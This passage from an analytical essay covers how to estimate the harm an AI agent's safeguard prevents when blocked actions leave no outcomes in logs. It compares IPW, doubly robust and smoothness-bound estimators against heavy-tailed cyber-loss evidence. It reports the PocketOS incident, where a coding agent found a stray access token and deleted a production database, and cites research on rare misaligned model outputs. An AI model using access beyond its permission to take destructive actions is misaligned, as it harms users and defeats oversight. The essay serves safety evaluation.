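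Clipping matters in the near violation from the previous section, where each band C call has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through. IPW is then unbiased, but in the 90% of logs where no band C call runs, the estimate is still about $99,000. If one call runs and causes $2,000 of harm, it counts 10,000 times and adds $20 million. The estimates average out to the correct total of $2,099,000 over many logs, but no single log produces an estimate near it. Clipping the weights at 1,000 makes the estimate more stable, since one such call then adds only $2 million, but it lowers the average to $299,000, far below the correct total.

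### Doubly robust estimators

A doubly robust estimator combines weighting with an outcome model, which predicts an action's harm from its recorded features. If g(x) is the prediction, the estimate has two terms:

estimate = sum over all proposed actions of t(x) × g(x)
  + sum over executed actions of [t(x) / e(x)] × (Y − g(x))

The first term adds up the model's predictions. The second uses the executed actions to measure and correct the errors in those predictions. If the propensities are right, this correction removes the model's errors on average. If the model is right, its errors average zero, so mistakes in the propensities don't bias the estimate. The estimator is called "doubly robust" because it works if either the propensities or the model is right.

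Suppose the model predicts harm correctly in band A but predicts $4 instead of $10 in band B. The first term then gives 9,000 × $4 = $36,000 for band B. The prediction is $6 too low for each of the 4,500 executed actions, and each error counts twice, which adds $54,000 and brings band B to the correct $90,000.

Band C has no executed actions, so the second term is empty and the model's prediction goes uncorrected. If the model predicts $50 per action, the estimate is $99,000 + $50,000 = $149,000, which is $30,000 too high in the first world and $1,950,000 too low in the second. Knowing the propensities exactly doesn't help, because band C's propensity is zero. The accuracy of the band C estimate depends entirely on how well the model extrapolates from the actions that ran.

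Sachdeva and colleagues found that a doubly robust estimator was among the best methods in their tests when the outcome model was good. When they trained the model on fewer input features, so that it fitted the rewards less well, the estimator's performance declined substantially. They warn that it has no mechanism to guard against such errors. Their image test is also an easier case than a safeguard's log. In that test, a policy picks one of ten labels for each picture. If it never tries a label on one picture, it has probably tried that label on many others, so the outcome model has relevant examples. A safeguard that blocks every action above a certain risk score leaves no examples from the high-risk range.

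One can also weight the parts of an action instead of the whole. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* gives an example with three items that a system always shows in the same order, so five of the six possible orders have no support. Weighting each item by position helps only slightly, because six of the nine combinations of item and position still have no support. For agents, this could be dangerous. A log may contain many deletions in temporary folders and many harmless reads of production data, so "delete" and "production data" each have support. But the harm comes from deleting production data, and the safeguard has blocked every action that does so.

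### What IPW gives for harm prevented

The log records $54,000 of harm with the safeguard, so we subtract $54,000 from each method's estimate of total harm without the safeguard to get its estimate of harm prevented.

| Estimate or world | Harm assigned to each band C action | Total without a safeguard | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPW, with or without clipping at 2 or more | $0 | $99,000 | $45,000 |
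| Self-normalized IPW | $1 | $100,000 | $46,000 |
| Doubly robust, if the model predicts $50 | $50 | $149,000 | $95,000 |
| First world (band C averages $20) | $20 | $119,000 | $65,000 |
| Second world (band C averages $2,000) | $2,000 | $2,099,000 | $2,045,000 |

All of the $45,000 from IPW comes from the coin flips in band B. The 1,000 blocks in band C add nothing to it, though they are presumably the main reason for having the safeguard. IPW captures 69% of the harm prevented in the first world and about 2% in the second. An operator can fairly report $45,000 as a minimum, but not as an estimate of the safeguard's worth.

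If a safeguard never randomizes, the IPW estimate of the harm it prevents is exactly zero, whatever it blocks. In *OSGuard* (2026), for example, a guardrail checks each action that a computer-use agent proposes, and an action it labels unsafe does not run. If a guardrail always gives the same verdict on the same input, every action that runs has a propensity of one and therefore a weight of one. The IPW estimate of harm without the guardrail then equals the harm recorded with it. *Breaking Determinism* (2025) describes the same lack of support in online advertising auctions, where the highest bidder always wins and the log never records how another ad would have performed.

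Suppose the operator in the running example replaces the coin flip in band B with a rule that always blocks. Recorded harm falls to $9,000, and the harm actually prevented rises by $45,000, to $110,000 in the first world or $2,090,000 in the second. But the IPW estimate of harm without a safeguard also falls to $9,000, so the estimated harm prevented drops from $45,000 to zero.

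## When the blocked actions carry most of the expected harm

In the running example, the always-blocked actions are 1% of the proposals, but their share of the expected harm could be much larger. With no safeguard, band C would account for $20,000 of the $119,000 in expected harm in the first world (17%) and $2,000,000 of the $2,099,000 in the second (95%). Bands A and B account for the other $99,000 in both worlds, so band C would account for more than half of the total if its 1,000 actions averaged more than $99 of harm each. One $100,000 deletion among 999 harmless commands would be enough.

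Because the log has no outcomes for band C, the claim that blocked actions carry most of the harm needs an argument. It has three premises:

1. Harm per action is heavy-tailed, so a few actions would cause a large part of the total.
2. The risk score ranks actions well enough that most of this harm falls among the blocked ones.
3. The blocked actions would have done that harm if they had run.

If harm were spread evenly, 1% of the actions would account for about 1% of it. If the score missed the harmful actions, they would run and their damage would appear in the log. If backups would have undone the damage, blocking the actions prevented little harm.

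### The share of harm held by the worst 1%

A common model of heavy-tailed losses is the Pareto law. If s is the smallest loss, the chance that a loss Y is larger than y is

P(Y > y) = (s / y)^α for y ≥ s

The tail exponent α determines how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. Losses above $100,000 are a hundred times rarer than losses above $10,000 when α is 2, but only ten times rarer when α is 1.

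To find the share of harm held by the worst fraction p of actions, let y_p be the loss that only a fraction p of them exceed. Setting (s / y_p)^α equal to p gives

y_p = s × p^(−1/α)

If α is above 1, the mean loss is s × α/(α − 1). The losses above y_p also follow a Pareto law with the same α, but their minimum is y_p, so their mean is y_p × α/(α − 1). They make up a fraction p of all losses, and their share of the total is therefore

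share = p × [y_p × α/(α − 1)] / [s × α/(α − 1)] = p × y_p / s = p^(1 − 1/α)

| Tail exponent α | Share of total harm held by the worst 1% |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 22% |
| 1.2 | 46% |
| 1.1 | 66% |

The worst 1% of actions account for at least half of the harm only if the Pareto tail index α is about 1.18 or lower. Harm can be heavy-tailed without being this concentrated. At α = 2, the variance is already infinite, but the worst 1% account for only a tenth of the total.

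Harm can also be concentrated simply because harmful actions are rare. Most agent actions do no harm, and a Pareto law can describe only the ones that do. If a fraction q of all actions is harmful, the worst fraction p of all actions is the worst p/q of the harmful ones, and it accounts for (p/q)^(1 − 1/α) of the total harm. If α = 2 and one action in ten is harmful, the worst 1% of actions account for 32% of the harm, compared with 10% if every action were harmful. If at most 1% of actions are harmful, the worst 1% account for all of the harm, whatever α is.

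At an α of 1 or below, the formula no longer applies because the mean is infinite. Larger losses are rarer, but not by enough to offset their size, so the expected harm keeps growing as one allows for bigger losses. In practice there is some ceiling on what a single action can destroy, which makes the mean finite again, but the answer then depends on the ceiling. Here are the results for losses of at least $1 with an α of 0.7, where any loss above the ceiling counts as the ceiling:

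| Ceiling on one loss | Mean loss | Share held by the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $24 | 40% |
| $10,000 | $50 | 71% |
| $1,000,000 | $208 | 93% |

Raising the ceiling on losses from $10,000 to $1 million quadruples the expected harm, even though losses below $10,000 are unchanged. An analyst who has never seen a loss near the ceiling has to set it based on what they know the agent can reach.

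An operator can also cap the possible loss. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) models a software provider with 10,000 subscribers that can lose at most $1,000 on each. Switching from thin-tailed to heavy-tailed costs with the same expected loss raised the 99th percentile of the provider's total loss by only about 2%, largely because the cap cut off the individual tails. The harm from an agent with a small spending limit, or with access to one unimportant database, is similarly capped, so the actions its safeguard blocks are less likely to account for most of the expected harm.

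### Evidence from cyber losses

The closest evidence on α comes from hacking, data breaches and system errors. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (2010) reports a tail exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1 for the number of personal identities (not dollars) lost per event, with the same distribution across types and sizes of organization. It also finds that the largest possible loss is finite and grows with the size of the organization.

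Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2023), in *Time dynamics of cyber risk*, estimated exponents for money lost, using incidents since 2001 from two commercial databases. The estimates were 0.90 and 0.97 for malicious incidents, and 0.64 and 1.15 for negligent incidents, which are closer to an agent's accidental deletion. All of these except 1.15 imply an infinite mean, but the estimates rest on the few dozen largest losses in each group. The 95% interval around 1.15 runs from 0.66, which implies an infinite mean, to 1.64, at which the worst 1% of losses would make up about 17% of the total.

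These databases also rely heavily on public reports, and one contains only losses above $100,000. Eling and colleagues looked for selection bias by comparing incidents from just before and after US states began requiring companies to disclose data breaches. If only large incidents had been reaching the database, the recorded incidents should have become smaller once disclosure was required. They found no clear decrease, though the test covers only US incidents involving personal data.

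The exponents also depend on the method. In *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity*, Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2023) analyzed 3,792 losses from one of the same databases and found that the exponents varied widely with the estimator and with how many of the largest losses they trimmed. They considered trimming because some of the huge sums may never have become realized losses. Depending on the approach, insurance against these losses ranged from affordable to impossibly expensive. Cyber complaints filed with France's Gendarmerie Nationale are evidence against the most extreme estimates, since a model fitted to them has a finite expected loss.

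More recent data also leave it unclear whether the mean is finite. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 to identify more than 150 events that each hit at least two organizations. They report an exponent of 1.74 for the probability density, which corresponds to a tail exponent α of 0.74. But they measured size by a weighted count of victims, and they could not rule out a lognormal distribution, which also produces very large events but always has a finite mean.

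Insurance claims and public databases cover only events that somebody thought worth reporting. An agent's log is more like the records Kuypers and Maillart used in *Designing Organizations for Cyber Security Resilience*. The security staff of one large US organization logged 60,767 incidents between November 2008 and January 2015, including lost laptops and false alarms, along with the hours spent on each. The 100 largest incidents, or 0.16% of the total, took 25% of the effort, so the largest 1% must have taken more than that.

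Kuypers and Maillart put the tail exponent at about 1.5. With that value, the Pareto formula predicts that the top 0.16% of incidents would take 12% of the effort, less than half the actual share. The prediction is probably too low because the formula applies one power law to every incident, whereas Kuypers and Maillart fitted theirs only to the tail and treated the most extreme incidents as outliers. A fitted exponent can therefore understate how concentrated harm is. Staff hours also leave out lost business and fines, which may be distributed differently.

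Past incidents may also be a poor guide because of what attackers want. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that most attackers want profit, so they tend to choose peripheral targets, while the few who want disruption would strike the systems that everyone depends on. In its model, the far tail of losses consists entirely of catastrophes caused by this second group, so a curve fitted to ordinary losses gives no information about the tail, however many years of data there are. The argument applies more to agents under an attacker's control than to accidents.

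The cyber data make it likely that a small share of incidents causes a large share of the harm. Whether the worst 1% cause more than half depends on whether α is nearer 1.1 or 1.5, and the estimates are too uncertain to tell.

### How many agent actions are irreversible

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) gives a rough idea of how many agent actions could do lasting damage. In a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers of Anthropic's public API, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic's Claude model classified each call from its context because privacy constraints prevented staff from inspecting the underlying data.

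If lasting harm came only from irreversible calls, the worst 1% of calls would account for all of it, without any assumption about α. But irreversible calls can be harmless. Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer, which usually does no damage. A reversible action can also be expensive, for example if it takes a website offline for a day. The 0.8% figure is therefore evidence that few actions have permanent effects, but it doesn't measure how much harm those effects do.

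The same analysis rated the risk of each call from 1 to 10, but these ratings can't replace the missing harm values. Anthropic treats them as comparative, so a call rated 6 is riskier than one rated 3 but not necessarily twice as harmful. Anthropic also left out groups of similar calls that came from too few customers, which may include some rare, dangerous uses.

### Whether the risk score finds the costly actions

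The Pareto share ranks actions by the harm they actually do, but the safeguard can rank them only by risk score. Let S be the share of harm held by the worst 1% of actions, and suppose the score puts a fraction r of those actions in band C, regardless of how costly each one is. The rest of band C is then made up of ordinary actions, which add less than one percentage point. Band C's share of the harm is therefore roughly

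r × S

If α is 1.2, S is 46%, and a score that catches half of the worst actions puts about 23% of the harm in band C. If α is 1.1, the score has to catch about three quarters of the worst actions for band C to hold half of the harm. A real score may do better if the most harmful commands are also the most blatant, such as one that drops a whole database, or worse if they look routine.

The log provides some evidence of whether the score tracks harm, because actions that the score misses do run. In the example, band B actions do a hundred times as much harm on average as band A actions, so the score tracks harm in the range where actions run. Estimating whether the trend continues into band C requires extrapolation, for example with the extreme-value methods used to forecast losses larger than any on record. The example takes the $99,000 for bands A and B as known, and that figure already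 includes any harm the score missed there.

In a real deployment, however, the operator has to estimate the harm in band A from the log, and a heavy tail makes that estimate unreliable. Suppose one band A action in a million destroys something worth $1 million. This adds $1 to the mean harm per action, ten times the $0.10 in the example, and $90,000 to band A's expected harm. But the log of 90,000 actions has a 91% chance of containing no such action. If it contains none, the operator would estimate band C's share of the harm at 17% in the first world and 95% in the second, when the true shares are 10% and 91%.

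In April 2026, a coding agent ran a command whose danger was hard to see in advance. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, was using the agent Cursor with the model Claude Opus 4.6. According to the AI Incident Database, on 24 April the agent was working on a task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete a storage volume, hosted by the cloud provider Railway, that held the company's production database.

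In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab reproduces the command. It specifies the volume to delete only by its identifier, a string of letters and digits. The same command with a test volume's identifier would have done little harm. A safeguard that reads only the command would therefore give both deletions about the same score. To tell them apart, it would have to look up what the volume contains.

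### What false alarms say about harm

A safeguard that can't tell the two deletions apart can still stop the costly one by blocking every volume deletion, but many of those blocks will be false alarms. The argument still holds when many of the blocked actions are harmless, because it concerns the total harm in band C, and a few costly actions can account for all of it.

Suppose 990 of the 1,000 blocked actions would have been harmless, making the false-alarm rate 99%. If the other ten would have cost $2,000 each, the total is $20,000 and the average harm m is $20, as in the first world. If they would have cost $200,000 each, the total is $2 million and m is $2,000, as in the second. The false-alarm rate is the same in both, so we can't tell from published false-alarm rates alone whether the blocked actions carry most of the harm.

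False alarms do matter if they displace harmful actions from band C. If a safeguard can block only 1% of actions without becoming a nuisance, and most of the actions it blocks are harmless deletions, it may let harmful actions through elsewhere. This lowers r in the formula above.

### Whether the damage would have lasted

A blocked action that looks catastrophic might have done little damage if it had run. The command might have failed because the agent lacked permission, or the data might have been a test copy. Anthropic believes many of the apparent data thefts in its sample were evaluations, in which case blocking them would not have protected anyone's data.

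Backups can also limit the damage, as they did at PocketOS, although early reports suggested otherwise. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote on 25 April that the deletion had also removed the volume's backups and the company had lost three months of reservations. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* reported that PocketOS had restored only a partial backup, leaving significant gaps.

Later accounts describe a much better outcome. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive both confirmed the recovery, and that it took about 30 minutes once the two were in contact. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full", and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back. These accounts rely on statements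 from the two companies, but Crane had publicly blamed Railway and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the recovery. Abdelwahab adds that the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disaster.

The lasting harm was therefore about 30 hours of disruption for PocketOS and the rental companies that use its software. If a safeguard had blocked the deletion, an analyst might well have credited it with saving the entire database, when it would have prevented only the disruption. Crane at first believed the data was gone, so even someone who knew the business well would probably have overestimated the harm prevented.

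In the running example, suppose band C actions would destroy data worth $2,000 each on average, but backups would restore 99% of that value at no cost. Then m is $20. The two worlds could contain the same commands and differ only in whether the backups work. For band C to account for less than half of the expected harm, backups and other protections would have to prevent about 95% of the loss. Bands A and B need no such adjustment, because the log records the harm that remained after any recovery.

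An operator can't treat the share of incidents that backups resolve as the share of losses they prevent, because backups may fail in the costliest incidents. If 99 of 100 deletions would each cost $10,000 without a backup, and the other also destroys the backups and costs $1 million, then backups reverse 99% of the deletions but prevent only about half of the loss. Backups also can't recall a leaked password or an email sent to the wrong customer.

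The harm an action would do also changes as protections improve. Kuypers and Maillart found that the largest incidents became less dominant over the six years they studied, and that encrypting laptop disks reduced the work caused by lost and stolen devices. At the time of the PocketOS deletion, deletions made through Railway's API took effect at once, while those made through its dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. Railway has since extended the 48-hour undo window to the API, so the same command would now probably do much less damage.

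## Extrapolating from the actions that ran

The log contains no information about m, the mean harm in band C. An operator who needs a figure anyway can predict it from the actions that ran, by continuing the steep rise in harm between bands A and B into band C. However, many different trends fit the same log, and they give very different predictions of m.

### Filling the gap with an outcome model

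The operator fits an outcome model to the executed actions and uses it to predict the harm of the blocked ones. The model always returns a prediction for a blocked action, because the log records the same features for blocked and executed actions.

Sachdeva and colleagues combine such a model with IPW. Their augmented estimator weights the executed actions as before and adds a prediction for every action that the logging policy never takes. With g(x) as the predicted harm, it becomes

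estimate = sum over executed actions of [t(x) / e(x)] × Y
  + sum over always-blocked actions of t(x) × g(x)

If the target policy has no safeguard, the first term is again $99,000. The second adds 1,000 times the model's average prediction for band C. The doubly robust estimator also uses predictions for bands A and B, but it treats band C the same way.

Proposition 2 of Sachdeva and colleagues gives the error that remains:

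bias = E[ sum over y in U(x) of π(y | x) × Δ(x, y) ]

Δ(x, y) is the predicted reward minus the true mean reward, and U(x) is again the set of unsupported actions. In the example, the bias is 1,000 × (average prediction − m). If the model predicts $500 per action, the estimate is $480,000 too high in the first world, where m is $20, and $1,500,000 too low in the second, where m is $2,000. Plain IPW is the special case where every prediction is zero.

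Errors on individual actions can cancel, since only the average prediction matters. But the sample size doesn't appear in the formula. A longer log makes the model more accurate in bands A and B but adds no outcomes in band C.

Sachdeva and colleagues consider an alternative to fitting a model, which is to give every unsupported action the lowest possible reward. For harm, this means assuming the highest possible damage. If one action can destroy at most $100,000, the 1,000 actions in band C add $100 million. This is a sensible precaution when choosing a policy, because it steers the choice away from untested actions. As an estimate of harm, however, the $100 million is only the assumed maximum multiplied by the number of actions.

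In their experiments, filling the gap with a fitted model usually led to better policies than assuming the worst. On the credit card data, however, the model seemed better at ranking actions than at predicting their rewards. A correct ranking is enough to choose the best action, but estimating harm prevented means adding up dollar amounts, so the predicted amounts must also be accurate.

### Three curves through the same two points

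The simplest outcome model for the running example uses only the band. It fits two averages, $0.10 in band A and $10 in band B, and has to predict the average in a third band.

| Continuation into band C | Mean harm in band C | Total without a safeguard | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: the same as band B | $10 | $109,000 | $55,000 |
| Straight line: add another $9.90 | $19.90 | $118,900 | $64,900 |
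| Constant multiplication: multiply by 100 again | $1,000 | $1,099,000 | $1,045,000 |

All three curves fit the two averages exactly, so we can't use goodness of fit to choose between them. The total could also be higher than constant multiplication implies. If the multiplier grew from 100 to 1,000, band C would average $10,000 and the total would be $10,099,000.

An analyst can pick one of these curves without noticing, simply by choosing a standard method. A random forest predicts by averaging the recorded outcomes of similar actions, so its predictions stay flat beyond the highest score in its data. A linear regression continues in a straight line, and a linear model of the logarithm of mean harm multiplies the predicted harm by a constant factor for each additional point of score. Switching between these methods can change the total tenfold.

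Sachdeva and colleagues take an approach similar to the flat curve. They use the supported actions with the lowest propensities as substitutes for the unsupported ones, reasoning that these are the closest available. In the example, the substitutes would come from band B, which gives $10. However, they use this estimate only to choose a tuning parameter, which requires identifying the best setting but not estimating its value correctly.

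The estimate for band C also depends on the scale of the risk score. The table treats the bands as equally spaced, but the safeguard would give the same verdicts on any scale that kept the scores in the same order. If the average scores are 0.01, 0.1 and 0.9, a straight line through the first two bands puts band C at $98. If the analyst first converts the scores to log-odds, a common way of rescaling probabilities, the line puts band C at about $28. Neither scale is more correct unless one is known to track harm.

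### What would justify a curve

A real log has thousands of different scores, so an operator can test a curve where outcomes exist. For example, the operator can fit the curve to band A alone and compare its predictions with the recorded harm in band B. A flat curve would fail this test badly, predicting $0.10 where the true average is $10. But passing the test only shows that the curve holds from band A into band B, and it may not hold into band C.

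An extrapolation is better supported when the operator knows why harm rises. Suppose the only harm from deleting rows in a database is the cost of restoring them, at one cent per row. The log records how many rows each command would delete, and the safeguard blocks every command that would delete more than 10,000. The commands that ran cost up to $100 each. A blocked command that would delete a million rows should cost $10,000, if restoring each row still costs one cent. That deletion is a hundred times larger than the largest one the safeguard allows, but the operator can check whether the cost per row would stay the same by looking at how restoration works.

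Now suppose the database keeps a temporary copy of deleted rows, but only for deletions of up to 10,000 rows. Larger deletions are permanent, and their cost depends on what the lost data was worth. The recorded costs still lie exactly on the line of one cent per row, with no sign that the line ends at the cutoff.

In practice, the cutoff is likely to fall where the mechanism that produces harm changes, because safeguard designers tend to block actions at the point where reversible changes become irreversible, or where test data gives way to production data. A curve fitted to outcomes below the cutoff then describes the wrong mechanism for the blocked actions.

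Adding the missing feature to the model doesn't solve the problem. If the safeguard blocks every deletion of production data, all the executed deletions involve test data, so the log contains no evidence about how production data affects harm. A random forest can't split on a feature that never varies, and regression software typically drops it. Both then predict the same harm for a production deletion as for a test deletion.

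### Limiting how fast harm can change

Khan and colleagues replace the curve with a weaker assumption, which gives an interval instead of a single number. They assume that mean harm changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two actions. With h(x) as the mean harm of actions with record x, this means

|h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ L × d(x, x′)

Here d(x, x′) is the distance between two records, on a scale the analyst has to choose. Mathematicians call a function with this property L-Lipschitz.

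Each executed action then limits the harm of each blocked one. If x is a blocked action and x′ ranges over the executed actions,

lower limit for h(x) = the largest value of h(x′) − L × d(x, x′)
upper limit for h(x) = the smallest value of h(x′) + L × d(x, x′)

If harm can't be negative, a lower limit below zero is raised to zero. Khan and colleagues prove that averaging these limits over the blocked actions gives the tightest interval the assumption allows. Comparing blocked actions with each other never tightens the interval. A route from an executed action to a blocked one through a second blocked action is at least as long as the direct route, so the direct limit is at least as tight.

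In the running example, let neighboring bands be one unit apart. Bands A and B differ by $9.90, so L must be at least $9.90.

| L per band | Mean harm in band C | Total without a safeguard | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9.90 | $0.10 to $19.90 | $99,100 to $118,900 | $45,100 to $64,900 |
| $990 | $0 to $1,000 | $99,000 to $1,099,000 | $45,000 to $1,045,000 |

With the smallest L consistent with the log, the upper limit is the straight line. Even the first world, with a mean of $20, falls just outside this interval. The interval includes constant multiplication once L reaches $990, and the second world once L reaches $1,990.

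The log therefore gives a minimum for L but no maximum. Khan and colleagues warn that outcomes may vary much faster where there is no overlap, and advise against choosing a single value of L in advance. They suggest finding the value of L that a decision depends on and then judging whether that value is plausible.

Suppose, for example, that the safeguard costs $200,000 in lost work. It pays for itself only if m is at least $155, because it then prevents $45,000 of harm in band B and $155,000 in band C. Under the smoothness assumption, m can be that high only if L is at least $145, about 15 times the difference between bands A and B. An operator who is sure that harm can't rise so steeply should conclude that the safeguard costs more than it saves, but no one should be sure of that limit if band C begins where production data begins.

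Khan and colleagues also mention a different assumption, that the mean outcome never falls as a risk score rises. In the example, this implies that m is at least $10 and the harm prevented is at least $55,000, without having to choose L. The assumption could still be wrong if most band C commands look alarming but would have failed for lack of permission.

### How the smoothness intervals performed

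Khan and colleagues tested their intervals on two data sets where they could calculate the right answer. The first is a standard yeast classification data set, from which they used 1,299 cases in four classes. A policy guessed the class of each case and scored one for a correct guess and zero for a wrong one. They removed overlap by barring the logging policy from any guess that a fitted model gave a probability below 5%.

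They then drew 10,000 samples of each size and counted how often the interval, widened by 0.01 at each end, contained the true value. With 10,000 cases per sample, the interval contained it 96.9% of the time for L = 3 and 98.4% for L = 5. Using only the fact that scores lie between zero and one gave 99.2%. But L = 5 is a weak assumption here, because two cases that differ by 0.2 on one of the eight measurements, each of which runs from zero to one, place no limits on each other.

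For L = 2, the success rate with 10,000 cases per sample was only 9.5%. In most samples, the model fitted to the observed cases already varied faster than this L allowed, so no valid interval existed. With 1,000 cases per sample, the fitted model never exceeded this limit. More data exposed a bad choice of L in this study, but in a safeguard's log, more data could do this only by showing steeper changes than L allows within or between bands A and B.

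The second data set records clicks on featured articles on Yahoo's front page in May 2009. Yahoo had chosen the articles at random, so Khan and colleagues could estimate the click rate of other policies directly for comparison. From one hour of data, they kept 10,086 of 16,628 visits to imitate a logging policy that never showed certain articles to users it considered unlikely to click. They then evaluated policies that showed those articles more widely, with overlap missing for 4.3% to 16.8% of visits.

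The outcome model on its own overestimated the click rates. When 4.3% of visits lacked overlap, the smoothness intervals with L = 1 were 91.5% narrower than intervals based only on the possible range of outcomes. They were 73.5% narrower when 16.8% of visits lacked overlap. For the larger values of L, the smoothness intervals consistently overlapped with the 95% confidence intervals from the random data.

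These results are encouraging for gaps like those tested, but a safeguard's gap is harder to extrapolate across for two reasons. The tests measured clicks and correct guesses, which can't exceed one, so even the widest interval was finite. Khan and colleagues also made the gaps by removing outcomes from complete data, so they had no reason to expect a jump at the edge. At a safeguard's cutoff, two nearly identical commands can differ enormously in harm, which no moderate L allows.

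### Penalizing extrapolation

The straight-line prediction for band C is a weighted average of the two recorded means, with a weight of 2 on band B and −1 on band A:

2 × $10 − 1 × $0.10 = $19.90

The negative weight takes the result above $10, the higher of the two means. *Regularizing Extrapolation in Causal Inference* (Arbour, Parikh and colleagues, 2026) uses negative weights as a measure of extrapolation. Methods such as IPW and random forests have no negative weights and rely less on an assumed curve. Linear regression allows negative weights, which help it match a target outside the data but make it depend more on the curve being right.

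Arbour and colleagues describe a "bias-bias-variance" trade-off between three sources of error. The first is bias from imbalance, where the weighted data still differ from the target. The flat curve has this bias because it puts all its weight on band B, one band below the target. The second is bias from using negative weights when the true relationship doesn't have the assumed form. The third is variance, or random error, which grows as the weights become larger.

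Their method chooses the weights that minimize

imbalance + λ × (sum of squared weights) + γ × (penalty on negative weights)

The analyst sets λ and γ. If γ is zero, the method doesn't penalize negative weights, and if γ is very large, it avoids them completely. If we ignore the variance term and require the weights to sum to one, raising γ in the example lowers the prediction for band C from $19.90 to $10. An intermediate γ gives weights of 1.5 and −0.5, which predict $14.95 and correspond to a point halfway between bands B and C.

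In a simulation, Arbour and colleagues used ten data points and a target outside the region those points covered. When the true relationship was linear, any penalty on extrapolation increased the error. When the relationship included squared and interaction terms, the error was lowest at a moderate penalty, because some extrapolation reduced the error but too much increased it. An operator doesn't know which case applies to band C.

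Arbour and colleagues therefore recommend trying a range of values for γ to see how much the estimate depends on the assumed form. They did this with data from a trial of 1,271 people that compared methadone with buprenorphine for opioid addiction. The trial included few Hispanic women with a history of amphetamine and benzodiazepine use, so estimating the effect on relapse in this group required extrapolation. Without a penalty, the estimates matched those from linear regression. As the penalty increased, they moved toward zero and in some settings changed sign, which would reverse the conclusion about which drug led to fewer relapses. Arbour and colleagues advise caution about the estimates for this group and say more representative trial data are needed.

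An estimate that changes sign is a clear warning, but a stable estimate may still be wrong. In the running example, varying γ gives a range of $10 to $19.90, far below the $1,000 from constant multiplication. The range is narrow because every estimate in it starts from a straight line. Varying γ in the same way on the logarithm of mean harm would give a range of $10 to $1,000.

### Forecasting rare events from the largest values

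Extreme-value theory describes how the largest values in a sample grow as the sample gets bigger, so it is a natural candidate for predicting harm larger than any on record. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses it to predict failures that are too rare to show up in testing but likely to occur among the far larger number of queries after release.

They work with the elicitation probability p of a query, which is the chance that a model's response to it shows some unwanted behavior. A query that produces a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts will usually look safe in a test, but its p is 0.001 rather than zero. They convert p into a score

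ψ = −log(−log p)

and use a result from extreme-value theory that holds for many distributions. For high enough scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line:

log P(score > ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in a small test set and extend it to predict the highest scores in a much larger set.

In one experiment, researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and measured how likely Claude models were to give specific harmful instructions. They then used a sample of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a lognormal distribution to the whole sample. When they used 900 queries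 to predict the result for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

They also tested whether system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model, would lead it to choose misaligned answers, such as power-seeking ones, to multiple-choice questions. The average error in the highest probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. So extrapolation from the largest values can work reasonably well over one to three orders of magnitude, at least for these behaviors.

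The method requires the test queries and the later queries to come from the same distribution. A random sample of 1,000 queries then contains about the same proportion of dangerous ones as the later queries, and its ten highest scores represent the top 1% of all queries. A safeguard's log of executed actions doesn't represent the top of the distribution, because the safeguard blocked the actions it rated most dangerous.

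Blocking the most harmful actions can make a forecast far too low. Suppose that harm follows the Pareto law from the previous section, with a minimum of $1 and a tail exponent α of 1.2, and that the safeguard blocks exactly the 1,000 most harmful of 100,000 actions. The cutoff is then about $46, and the ten largest recorded harms are all about that large. A Pareto tail fitted to those ten values would be so thin that the predicted maximum for a hundred times as many actions would be only about $47. Without the safeguard, one action in 100,000 would do more than about $14,700 of harm.

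An operator who knows how many actions were blocked can correct part of this. The largest recorded harm ranks 1,001st among all the actions rather than first, and fitting the tail with the correct ranks recovers the exponent of 1.2. The correction works only because the safeguard in this example ranks actions perfectly by harm and the same power law holds above the cutoff. Real safeguards make ranking errors, and the power law would no longer hold after a change from test data to production data.

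Risk scores don't have this problem, because the safeguard scores every proposed action, including those it blocks. An operator could therefore use extreme-value methods to forecast how high scores will go when the agent makes a hundred times as many proposals. Converting those scores into dollars would still require one of the curves above.

### Assuming that consistent blocks are correct

An operator could treat the blocks as evidence of harm instead of extrapolating from the actions that ran. This applies a proposal by De-Arteaga and colleagues to accept experts' judgment as the true outcome for types of cases that the experts almost always refuse.

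They tested it in 2018 on calls to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using the first referral for each of 47,305 children. Call workers decide which reports to investigate, and only an investigation can reveal whether a child is later placed outside the home. The researchers fitted a model to the workers' decisions. If the model gave a report less than a 5% chance of being investigated, they added the report to the training data as a case with no placement.

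On the real data, this made no difference to overall accuracy, probably because the model could rarely predict that confidently that a report would be dismissed. In a partly artificial version of the data, the workers' confident dismissals were correct by construction. There, a model trained only on investigated cases performed poorly on the dismissed ones, and adding the workers' judgments corrected this. This shows that the method can transfer knowledge from experts to a model, but the test assumed that the experts were right.

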